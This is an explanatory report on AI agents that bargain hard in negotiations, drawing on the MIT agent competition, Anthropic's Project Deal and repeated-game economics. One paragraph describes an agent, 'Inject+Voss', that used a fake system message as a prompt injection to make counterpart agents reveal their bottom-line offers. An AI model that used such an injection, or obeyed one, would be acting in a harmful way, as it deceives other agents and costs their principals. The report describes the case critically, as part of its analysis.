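# Hard bargaining by AI agents: single-deal gains and long-run costs

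## What hard bargaining is, and where AI agents do it

Hard bargaining means seeking a larger share of the gains from a deal through extreme opening offers, small concessions, ultimatums or threats to walk away. Social scientists have studied it among people for decades. Companies now also use AI agents to negotiate. These programs exchange offers with the other side and sometimes close the deal without a person's approval. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal, and the person, firm or agent on the other side is the counterparty.

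An agent that bargains hard, demanding more and conceding less, may get its principal a better price. It may also lead a supplier to pad the next quote or a customer to tell others to stay away.

### One sale in numbers

Suppose a workshop owner wants to sell a used machine. A scrap dealer has offered her 60 for it, so she will not accept less. A potential buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere for 100, so he will not pay more. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept given the best alternative to this deal. The difference between them, 40, is the surplus, the total gain the two sides can share by making a deal. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. If they fail to agree, which is called an impasse, she sells to the scrap dealer, he buys elsewhere, and neither gets any of the surplus.

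*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) describes a sale in general terms. If the item is worth *v* to the buyer and costs the seller *c*, a sale at price *p* gives the buyer *v − p* and the seller *p − c*. These gains add up to *v − c*, whatever the price. Haggling over price alone therefore moves surplus from one party to the other without creating any. Negotiation scholars call this distributive bargaining.

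Neither party usually knows the other's reservation value. The buyer must guess the seller's 60 from what she asks and how quickly she comes down, which gives her a reason to ask for a lot and come down slowly. This uncertainty is also one reason negotiations fail when both sides could have gained from a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that trade between two parties with private information of this sort cannot be fully efficient. Another reason is that people reject terms they find unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off. Ochs and Roth found signs of this in a 1989 experiment where two people took turns proposing how to divide a sum and both received nothing if the last offer failed. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) repeated the game with an AI agent as one of the players. Participants became more willing to accept an unfair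 offer from the agent when its earnings might go to another person, so having a principal behind an agent can change how a counterparty responds.

Most commercial deals involve more than one issue. Suppose that delivery this week is worth an extra 15 to the buyer of the machine and costs the seller 5 to arrange. With delivery included, he will pay up to 115 and she needs at least 65, so the surplus grows from 40 to 50. At a price of 90, each side gains 25, which is better for both than 80 without delivery. Bargaining that enlarges the surplus is called integrative. The usual method is log-rolling, which Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, define as exchanging concessions across different issues to create mutual gains. Pactum, a company that sells negotiating agents to large buyers, says its agents do this with payment terms, for instance by offering a supplier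 a volume commitment in return for waiting longer to be paid. A supplier short of orders may well value the guaranteed volume more than it minds the wait. The two sides must still divide the larger surplus, and either can bargain hard over its share.

### Hard tactics, and how they differ from deception

In the sale of the machine, the main hard tactics would look like this:

- an extreme opening offer: the seller asks 140, far more than she expects to get;
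- small concessions: she comes down by 2 each time the buyer goes up by 10;
- an ultimatum: she names 90 and refuses to discuss any other figure;
- a threat to walk away: she will sell to the scrap dealer tonight unless the buyer reaches 90;
- delay: she lets the days pass, knowing that he needs a machine sooner than she needs the money.

An exchange that Deng and colleagues print in full includes several of these tactics. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model long since surpassed, haggle over an item that cost the seller 1,000 and was worth 1,100 to the buyer. They prompted the seller to be strategic, aggressive and patient. It opened at 2,000 and then dropped to 1,500. When the buyer offered 1,050, which would have split the surplus evenly, the seller countered with 1,200. In private notes that the buyer did not see, the seller wrote that 1,050 was acceptable and that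 a higher price seemed possible. The two eventually closed a deal. The seller bargained hard even though it could not make up a story about the item or about other buyers, since the rules allowed each agent to send only an offer, an acceptance, a rejection or a notice that it was leaving.

Deception is separate from hard bargaining. It means causing the counterparty to believe something false, or making a promise one does not intend to keep. The workshop owner who refuses to go below 80 is bargaining hard. She is turning down prices between 60 and 80 that would leave her better off, and she risks losing the sale, but she has told the buyer nothing untrue. If she falsely says that the scrap dealer has bid 80, she is deceiving him. He now thinks her reservation value is 80 and the surplus is 20, so he may agree to 90 because he believes they will each gain 10, when she will actually gain 30.

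The same distinction applies in commercial practice. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiating agent called Ana for software purchases, reports that Ana saved one customer 21.3% on a contract by using information about other vendors' prices. Using real prices this way is a familiar kind of hard bargaining, but inventing them would be deception.

Some cases are close to the line between hard bargaining and deception. A seller who keeps quiet about her limit of 60 deceives nobody, since the buyer knows that she has a limit and is withholding it. A seller who says that 80 is her final price, but would take 75 tomorrow, gives the buyer a false belief about her intentions. That counts as deception on the definition above, though many negotiators would call it a normal part of bargaining. The distinction matters later in this report because the buyer can see a refusal as it happens and decide at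 once how to respond, whereas he learns of a deception afterwards, if at all, and then has reason to doubt everything else the seller told him.

### Three settings

How much a hard bargainer stands to lose depends on who can respond. In a single deal between strangers, only the buyer can respond to a tough seller, and only by walking away. A seller who holds out for 95 instead of 80 gains 15 if the buyer gives in and loses 20 if the buyer leaves, with no later consequences. Experimenters often create this setting on purpose. Fu and colleagues had participants play ten rounds and re-matched them at random before each one, so that nobody could count on meeting the same counterparty again.

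When the same two parties expect to deal repeatedly, the outcome of one deal can affect the next. A buyer who paid 95 this year can open with a lower offer next year, demand more in return for every concession, or buy from someone else. How much this should matter to the seller depends on how easily the buyer can leave and on how much she values later deals relative to the present one, which economists express as a discount factor.

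In a market where others learn of past conduct, people who have never dealt with the seller can also respond to hers by opening lower, asking for guarantees or staying away. This can happen only if news of her conduct spreads and people can still connect it to her. People have had a long time to arrange both in human markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a review of experiments on how AI agents behave in groups, observes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose". This is truer of the agent than of its principal. A supplier dealing with Walmart's agent may not know or care which software it is facing, but it knows that Walmart is the customer.

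### Where AI agents negotiate now

The most developed commercial use is procurement, the buying of goods and services by companies. A large company has thousands of suppliers, and its buyers have time to negotiate with only some of them. Fortune (2021) described Pactum's business as the "long tail" of remaining contracts, each too small to justify a negotiator's time but together worth a good deal of money. The division of labour has changed little since. According to a Procurement Magazine (2026) interview about Pactum, people handle strategic suppliers and major contracts, and the agents handle the majority, with whom nobody was negotiating before. So the typical counterparty of such an agent is a small supplier facing a very large customer. The supplier has little power to retaliate, but it may well deal with the same customer again next year.

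Walmart is the best-known user. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, it began using Pactum's system operationally in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled one by one. Revilla and Saenz (2025) count Walmart among the fully autonomous cases in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, which draws on more than six years of research with companies that use such tools. Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently purchased items without human approval. Replenishment means buying the same goods again, usually from the same firm, so it typically involves repeated dealing.

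The published results for Walmart deserve some caution because several come from Pactum, which sells the software. Fortune cites Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand for a gain in profitability of 2.8% to 6.8% per supplier deal, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats the company's figure of 3% average savings across 2,000 suppliers. Pactum's customer page also claims that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign on payment terms preferred the agent to a human. Procurement Magazine puts the share at 80% and Fox Business at roughly 75%. Suppliers may well like an agent that answers promptly, but a firm that depends on Walmart's orders has reasons to speak well of Walmart's software, and its preference for the process doesn't show how it will price its next bid.

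Evidence on the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms operator Vodafone is thinner. GlobeNewswire (2026), in a release about an MIT competition between negotiating agents, lists both alongside Walmart as companies that already use such agents for supplier deals at scale. Revilla and Saenz describe more supervised systems. At Maersk, the AI got better prices after more rounds of negotiating with a specific supplier, and a human expert approved the final agreement. At Vodafone, a semi-autonomous system negotiated maintenance and operations contracts. Vodafone lists contract negotiation among the functions of its invitation-only "Autonomous Procurement Platform" for suppliers, which fits their account but doesn't show how much of the negotiating the software does. The Maersk result is relevant to repeated dealing because an agent that gets better prices from the same supplier round after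 round is learning either what that supplier needs or how much it will concede, and the supplier's response may depend on which it is.

Rand gives another example from Maersk in *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*. A couple of weeks before a ship reaches port, the agent contacts local truckers and agrees on routes and prices. The truckers get guaranteed volume, and Maersk doesn't have to rush to find truckers when the ship arrives. Each agreement is short, but the ships return to the same ports, and Maersk probably deals with many of the same truckers again.

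Software purchases involve both new and returning counterparties. Vertice claims that its agent Ana has handled more than 4,000 live negotiations, with average savings of 18%, and its examples include renewals with existing vendors. Customers can give Ana their history with a vendor and choose the tone it writes in. Ana may also negotiate with the same vendor many times for different customers, so the vendor could form a view of Ana as well as of each customer. One customer's instruction to be tough might then affect how vendors treat the next customer.

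Bots that haggle with consumers are closer to the first setting. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, which negotiates prices with shoppers at the online clothing retailer ASOS, and a bargaining agent built on a language model at Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Two people trading a used item on Xianyu will rarely meet again. But ASOS wants its shoppers to return, so even a small haggle is part of a longer relationship for the retailer.

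Trials in which agents represent both sides are still small. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week, with no human intervention once trading began. In the version that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees could choose how their agents should behave. One asked for lowball offers, while another wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler" because he was trading with coworkers. His concern is relevant to the third setting, in which people who are not party to a deal hear how it went.

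Anthropic seems to be still working out how firmly an AI agent should bargain. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian report that relays the Financial Times, the company has approached legal specialists to learn how lawyers press a client's interests while staying fair. It wants to know how insistent an agent should be, when it should check with its user and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

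The commercial agents with the longest record mostly negotiate with suppliers they will deal with again, while Project Deal and the Osaka experiment measured results one deal at a time. A tactic can do well in such a test and still be a poor one for Walmart to use every year on the same firms. The rest of this report covers the conditions under which a strategy that wins a single deal stops producing gains, or becomes unusable because nobody will deal with whoever uses it.

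## What hard bargaining gains and loses in a single deal

Hard tactics raise the seller's price by changing what the buyer believes about the machine or about the lowest price she will accept, or by convincing him that she cannot come down. They can also drive him away, so a tough seller accepts a lower chance of selling in return for a higher price.

### How toughness raises the price

Extreme opening offers work through anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just heard, even an uninformative one. A buyer who hears 140 thinks of reasons why the machine might be worth 140, such as its maker or its condition. He then adjusts downwards but tends to stop too early. In three experiments that Galinsky and Mussweiler published in 2001, whichever party made the first offer got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The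 advantage disappeared when the other party focused on facts that conflicted with the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives or reservation price. The buyer of the machine can protect himself by asking what a scrap dealer would pay for it. He may also decide that a seller who asks 140 for something available elsewhere for 100 isn't worth his time, and walk out.

Language models learn from human-written text, so they may well have picked up the same habit. One sale in Project Deal, a market where AI agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings, looks like an example. Anthropic ran several versions of the market side by side, and the same lab-grown ruby sold in two of them. One agent asked $60 and got $65 after several parties bid, while the other asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. But the two agents ran on different models, so the opening price may not explain the whole difference.

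Conceding slowly signals that a seller's limit, the lowest price she will accept, is high. Suppose the buyer thinks her limit is equally likely to be 60 or 85, and he offers 80. A seller with a limit of 85 will always refuse, because she would lose 5 by accepting. A seller with a limit of 60 would gain 20 by accepting and may lose it all by refusing, so perhaps she refuses only half the time. After a refusal, the probability that the limit is 85 rises from one half to two thirds, which gives the buyer good reason to offer more. A seller whose limit is 60 profits from the higher offer without having said anything false.

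A refusal is informative only because refusing is riskier for a seller who has more to gain from the deal. If every seller refused 80 regardless of her limit, the buyer would learn nothing from a refusal. This may become a problem for companies that use AI agents. A company can run one program with the same schedule of concessions against thousands of suppliers, and fear of losing a deal does not affect the program. A supplier who knows this has less reason to infer the company's limit from a refusal.

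Commitment, by contrast, works regardless of what the buyer thinks the seller would like to do. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up her freedom to concede. Suppose the workshop owner hands the sale to an agent with orders to accept nothing below 95, then makes herself unreachable. The buyer now gains 5 if he pays 95 and nothing if he refuses, so he will pay if he cares only about money.

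This requires the buyer to know about the order and believe that nobody can reverse it. An AI agent makes it easy to impose such an order, since the principal can set the limit in software. Proving to the buyer that the limit exists is much harder, because he sees only a message about it. If the message is false, the seller is deceiving him. Even if it is true, the buyer may have ordered his own agent not to go above 85, in which case both sides have committed themselves and lose a surplus of 40. He may also refuse 95 because he finds the split insulting.

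### The trade-off between share and probability

An agent's expected payoff from a single deal is the probability of reaching the deal multiplied by the share of the surplus the agent would get from it. In an invented example with a surplus of 100, one agent proposes an even split and the other holds out for 65.

| | Fair agent | Hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 95% | 80% |
| Agent's share of a deal | 50 | 65 |
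| Agent's expected payoff | 47.5 | 52 |
| Counterparty's expected payoff | 47.5 | 28 |
| Both together | 95 | 80 |

The hard agent averages 4.5 more than the fair agent. It stays ahead as long as its chance of a deal is above 47.5 divided by 65, or about 73%, so it can lose up to 23% of the deals the fair agent would have closed before its advantage disappears. The counterparty's expected payoff falls by 19.5, far more than the hard agent gains, because the extra failed deals destroy surplus the two could have shared.

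For a company with many such deals, averages matter more than any one outcome. Over 1,000 negotiations, the hard agent would earn an average of 52,000 for its principal, with about 200 failures, and the fair agent 47,500, with about 50. Failures may also cost the principal something beyond the lost surplus, such as staff time spent finding another supplier. Because the hard agent has 150 more failures, an extra cost of 30 per failure would cancel its advantage of 4,500.

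How hard to bargain also depends on what the seller knows. Suppose the workshop owner believes that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, and she must name one final price. At 80 she is sure to sell and gains 20 over her own limit of 60. At 90 she sells three times out of four and gains 30 each time, an average of 22.5. At 100 she sells half the time and gains 40, an average of 20, and at 110 the average drops to 12.5. Her best price is 90, so some toughness raises her average gain, but too much lowers it. Even at 90 she loses one sale in four, although all of those buyers would have paid more than 60.

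She should ask for more if she has a better alternative. If the scrap dealer offered 80 instead of 60, her best final price would be 100, because failing to agree would cost her less. For the same reason, a tactic that suits a large buyer with many suppliers may be a mistake for a firm that needs this particular deal.

None of this shows how likely a deal is when one AI agent bargains hard with another. If counterparties rarely walk away, the hard agent's chance of a deal might stay near 95%, and it would lose little by bargaining hard. Several groups have since tested this.

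### The MIT competition

The largest test is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues at MIT held online in February 2025. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations and participants from more than 40 countries. Earlier descriptions put the number of negotiations at about 120,000, roughly the size of the final round alone.

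Each participant wrote a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, which the organisers gave to a language model along with a role and the details of a scenario. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was cheap enough for a tournament of this size. The organisers set the model to vary its output very little, so that agents would stick closely to their prompts. They also told each agent to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the participant's advice. Differences in results should therefore come mostly from the prompts.

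In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, which meant 392 negotiations per agent in each scenario, so none could do well just by drawing weak opponents.

For the table and the chair, an agent scored the difference between the price and its best alternative, or zero if it reached no deal. The two contracts covered several issues, each worth a different number of points to each side. One agent could earn at most 3,500 points, and it received 500 if there was no deal. The organisers also recorded the total value the two sides created, the number of messages they exchanged, and subjective value, meaning how the counterparty felt afterwards about the terms, itself, the process and the relationship.

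The counterparties were AI agents, which gave their ratings by answering a questionnaire that psychologists had designed for people. To check this method, the researchers had an AI agent read transcripts of negotiations in which people had taken part and answer on those people's behalf. Its 228 ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own, a real but loose connection. Whether such ratings predict what a counterparty does next time is a separate question, covered later in this report.

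The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and again for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and firm and pressing one's own interests, for instance by setting aggressive anchors or using one's alternatives as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model. Agreement was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is a perfect match.

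The researchers then used regressions to estimate how each outcome varied with the two scores. In the deals they closed, more dominant agents claimed a larger share of the surplus and warmer agents claimed a smaller one, but warmer agents closed more deals. When the researchers also counted failed negotiations, warmer agents had better results on every main measure, including the value they claimed for themselves, and more dominant agents also claimed more value. Both traits could therefore raise an agent's earnings, warmth by making a deal more likely and dominance by increasing the agent's share.

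In the chair scenario, agents reached a deal 68% of the time on average, but individual agents' rates ranged from 40% to 86%. An agent with a 40% rate would have to make 1.7 times as much per deal as an average agent to earn the same overall. Agents' average earnings over the chair negotiations ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. Deal rates for the employment and rental contracts were similar to those in the chair scenario, averaging 69% and 63%.

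The creator of an agent called "The Art of the Deal" told it to use "ruthless tactics" and said that fairness did not matter. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value at all. In the formula above, its probability of reaching a deal fell further than its share of the value rose. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport before everything, think of itself as a therapist, and use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed and created value, and left its counterparties satisfied.

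The creator of "Therapist 2.0" wanted as much for the agent as the creator of "The Art of the Deal" did, but chose a friendlier way to get it, so the agent is hardly an example of soft bargaining. In the transcripts, positive language, thanks and questions were more common among warm agents and were associated with more deals and higher earnings. Long conversations, which were typical of dominant agents, were associated with impasses. One possible reason is that an agent that asks questions learns roughly what the other side's limit is, and can press for a good price without going past it.

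Another agent, "Inject+Voss", found the limit by cheating. It used prompt injection, which means slipping text into a conversation so that a language model takes it for an instruction. It sent what looked like a system message, asking the counterparty to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final, and assuring it that the answers would stay hidden. It then rejected anything worse than the counterparty had revealed, asking, "How am I supposed to do that?" The agent was among the best at claiming value, but it came in the bottom 12% for how its counterparties felt about the negotiation. Because the agent relied on deception, we can learn little about hard bargaining from its success, except that knowing the other side's limit removes most of the risk in making a tough demand.

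The creator of the overall winner, "NegoMate", instead had it reason in writing before each negotiation about its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. An agent that has set its limits in advance should be harder to anchor, though the researchers did not test that directly. The prompt that earned the most points on the two contracts used the same approach and kept the agent's reasoning hidden from the other side. That agent also received the second-highest ratings from counterparties in the competition.

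Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had expected ruthlessness to win. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant even after the organisers had told them how their first agents performed. The researchers suspect that competitive pressure led people to sacrifice warmth. The preliminary round may also have contributed because it involved only a price, and toughness looks more attractive when there are no other terms to trade.

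The headline finding, that AI agents will not tolerate a ruthless negotiator, goes further than the evidence supports. The researchers scored the wording of prompts and did not randomly assign a style to each agent, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. The dominance score is also only a rough measure of how hard an agent bargains in its offers, because a prompt can tell an agent to be firm without making its concessions any smaller. Participants knew that the ranking would reward good impressions and short negotiations as well as money. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the study shows only when that model walks away from another copy of itself. A newer model might tolerate more, or defend itself better.

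In Walsh's article, Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly. A small supplier facing Walmart's agent is in much the same position. A hard agent's chance of a deal could stay high in that case because the supplier has poor alternatives, regardless of how well the agent bargains.

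### Project Deal and Project Swap

In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions made no measurable difference. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same 69 people and the same goods. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one after answering a survey about all four.

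Each participant's instructions to their agent came from a short interview with Claude. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic later had Claude read the interviews and judge who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from those sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but chance could easily produce a difference that large (p = 0.43). The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 18.

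When aggressive sellers made a sale, they got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was not significant either. The data are also consistent with aggressive buyers saving two or three dollars on each purchase, a sizable share of the $12 median price.

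The adjustment for asking prices makes the result harder to interpret. A high asking price is one of a hard bargainer's main tools. If it raised the final price by anchoring the buyer, holding it constant removes part of the effect of bargaining hard. But a seller may ask more because she has a better bicycle, in which case the adjustment is right. Anthropic's data do not show which explanation is correct. The safer reading is that telling an agent to be aggressive gained little beyond what the owner's asking price had already gained.

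The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant wanted his to speak like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But adopting a style is much easier than knowing when to hold out for another $5, and the aggressive agents may have changed their tone more than their offers.

The choice of model mattered more, and here Anthropic assigned the models at random. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the mean price was about $20. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

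People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. A principal may therefore be unable to tell from the results that its agent is losing money. The stronger agents also took more of the surplus without making their deals look unfair, which may be hard for an agent that relies on lowball offers and ultimatums.

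Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each offered a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and struck deals on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their tastes. Given any two of those books, an agent picked the one its participant preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

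Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This time Anthropic could vary both, so the finding depends less on what sort of person asks for an aggressive agent. But swapping books leaves less room for hard bargaining than selling them for money. The gains come mostly from finding the right book for each reader, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what agents did not know about their owners, which hard bargaining does little to fix.

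### An optimiser that people often refused

The clearest case of hard bargaining succeeding comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 216 people with AI agents in the same trading game. Some of the agents were language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others were Bayesian agents, a more traditional kind of program that keeps a numerical estimate of what other players value, updates it whenever someone accepts or refuses a trade, and proposes the trade with the largest expected gain.

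The Bayesian agents earned the most, but other players often refused their proposals. Language models proposed cautious trades that gave more away, and other players rarely refused them. People took more risks than the language models and paid more attention to fairness, but the two groups had similar total gains.

These results fit the formula well. An agent that maximises probability times share will tolerate many refusals if the remaining deals are good enough. The language models' high acceptance rate may mean that they could have got better terms, just as a seller of the machine who never loses a buyer is probably asking too little.

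### Why the tests disagree

The studies tested different kinds of hard bargaining. "The Art of the Deal" was ruthless in both its manner and its demands, and its counterparties could react to both. The Bayesian agents were demanding only in their proposals, which they based on a running estimate of what others would accept. In Project Deal, an agent counted as aggressive if its owner had asked for that in an interview, and nobody knows how much the request changed the offers.

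The settings also differed in how much a refusal hurt the agent. An agent in the MIT competition that failed to agree on the price of the chair got nothing and had no one else to sell to. In the trading game, a player whose proposal was refused lost an opportunity but stayed in the game. Sellers in Project Deal could wait for another buyer. Toughness should work better where a refusal hurts less. The results of the competition and the trading game fit that expectation, but the two differ in too many other ways to prove it.

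Skill probably explains some of the rest. Hard bargaining works when an agent stops just short of the point where the other side leaves, and a better model may judge that point more accurately. This would help explain why the choice of model mattered more than the instructions in both of Anthropic's markets. It would also make it risky to tell a weak agent to be tough, because the agent would make larger demands without knowing when to stop.

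For a company choosing an agent today, the most useful evidence is the MIT finding that warmth and dominance raise earnings in different ways. An agent can be both demanding about terms and pleasant in conversation, and nothing in these tests suggests that rudeness earns a better price. How demanding the agent should be depends on the counterparty's alternatives and on how much the company would lose if the deal fell through. Results from an open market or a trading game are a poor guide to that loss when only one supplier makes a part the company needs.

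None of these researchers set out to measure how hard bargaining in one deal affects the next, and the MIT design ruled out any such effect. The same two agents met six times in the final round and could switch roles between meetings, but they began each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, and the organisers hid each agent's name from its counterparty.

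## When future deals outweigh the present one

In the invented example with a surplus of 100, the hard agent averaged 52 per negotiation and the fair agent 47.5. If the two sides negotiate every year, a counterparty that faces hard bargaining this year can bargain just as hard next year or take its business elsewhere. Either response can cost the agent's principal more than the extra 4.5 it gained.

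How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ. A company with a δ of 0.9 values a gain of 100 from next year's deal at 90 today, and the same gain a year later at 81. One reason to discount is interest. At 10% a year, 100 next year is worth about 91 now. Another reason is that the next deal may never happen. If there is an 80% chance that the company will still need the product next year, its δ falls from about 0.91 to about 0.73.

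### When the counterparty bargains hard in return

Suppose the counterparty bargains fairly until the agent turns hard, and then bargains hard in every later deal. Two hard bargainers will often fail to agree, so assume they average only 35 each. The agent earns 52 once and 35 from then on if it turns hard, compared with 47.5 every time if it stays fair. With a δ of 0.9, staying fair is worth 475 in total, and turning hard is worth 367. Turning hard is better only if δ is below about 0.26, which is the one-off gain of 4.5 divided by 17, the difference between 52 and 35.

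A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by bargaining hard, whatever the other does, but two hard bargainers both do worse than two fair ones. Researchers usually call the two moves "defect" and "cooperate". They give a player 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters any player whose δ is above 0.5 from defecting. The game leaves out offers, arguments and, in its usual form, the option of leaving, but much of the evidence on repeated dealing comes from it.

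Permanent retaliation also hurts the counterparty, which in the example gives up 12.5 per deal to punish the agent. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it answers one year of hard bargaining with one year of the same. Its weakness, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, is noise, meaning moves that a player makes by mistake or misreads. A supplier that raises its price because its costs have gone up may look like a hard bargainer, and a buyer's agent that retaliated automatically would start a feud.

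### What repetition permits

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repeated dealing can support cooperation between selfish parties. They called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published a proof. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version. If two players are patient enough and the game has no fixed end, they can sustain any feasible division of the gains that leaves each better off than it could guarantee itself alone. Under such an arrangement, neither player can gain by changing only its own conduct, and each would want to carry out its threats if the time came.

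The theorem covers unequal divisions as well as fair ones. Suppose the workshop owner sells the same buyer a machine every year, with her limit still at 60 and his at 100. A price of 80 can last because if she asks for 95 one year, he refuses and buys elsewhere, knowing that paying it once would encourage her to ask for it every year. A price of 95 can also last if he expects her never to ask for less, because he then gains 5 a year by paying and nothing by refusing. Both outcomes are consistent with two patient people who understand their interests perfectly. Rasmusen (1992) sums up the theorem as the finding that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes.

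Repetition therefore makes fair dealing possible but not inevitable. A company can't infer from the theorem that its agent should split the surplus evenly with a supplier it will meet every year. The arrangement they reach depends on what each expects of the other and how easily each could do without the other.

The parties also need to see enough of each other's conduct to respond to it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) considers players who observe only results that depend partly on chance. Its main condition is that one player's misconduct must produce a different pattern of results from another's. Suppose a buyer's slow payment and a supplier's poor workmanship both show up only as a disappointing year. Neither firm can then tell whom to blame, so a threat to punish the guilty party deters much less. Hard bargaining over price is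 usually easier to recognise because the counterparty sees the offers.

### When the counterparty can leave

A small supplier may be unable to retaliate against a large customer, but it can stop bidding. A simple calculation shows when that threat should matter to the customer. Let *F* be the average payoff per deal from bargaining fairly, *g* the extra payoff from bargaining hard, and *q* the chance in each round that a hard-pressed counterparty leaves for good. Suppose that a fair agent never drives its counterparty away. Its relationship is then worth

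*F* + δ*F* + δ²*F* + … = *F* / (1 − δ).

The hard agent earns *F* + *g* in the first round. After each round the relationship survives with probability 1 − *q*, so every further round counts for δ(1 − *q*) times as much as the one before. The relationship is worth

(*F* + *g*) / (1 − δ(1 − *q*)).

Setting the hard agent's total above the fair agent's and simplifying gives the condition under which hardness pays:

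δ < *g* / (*g* + *qF*).

The term *qF* is the fair payoff multiplied by the chance of losing it in each round. The larger *qF* is compared with *g*, the less a principal has to care about the future before hard bargaining becomes a mistake. The thresholds below use *F* = 47.5 and *g* = 4.5.

| Chance per round that the counterparty leaves (*q*) | Average number of deals before it leaves | Hardness pays only if δ is below |
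|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 |

For a company that discounts at 10% a year and is sure to need the product again, δ between annual contracts is about 0.91. Hard bargaining would lose the company money in every row of the table, even if it drove away only one supplier in a hundred each year. Losing so few suppliers outweighs the gain because hardness added less than a tenth to the fair payoff. If *g* were 15 instead of 4.5, a company with a *q* of 0.02 could have a δ as high as 0.94 and still gain from being hard.

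Hard bargaining pays in more cases when partners are easy to replace. If the agent can immediately find an equally good partner with probability *r* whenever one leaves, the chance of being left with nobody is *q*(1 − *r*). With a *q* of 0.2 and a 90% chance of replacement, the effective *q* is 0.02, and the threshold discount factor rises from 0.32 to 0.83. If the agent can always find a replacement at no cost, hard bargaining pays at any discount factor below 1. A retailer is close to that position when many firms want its orders. A manufacturer that buys a part from the only firm that makes it has no replacement, though the supplier may also have nowhere else to sell.

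But replacement is rarely free. The company has to find the new supplier, check its quality and connect it to its systems. If a replacement is always available but costs *K*, a patient principal gains *g* per round from hard bargaining and loses *qK* on average. If *q* is 0.2, a replacement cost above 22.5, about half the value of one fair deal, wipes out the gain.

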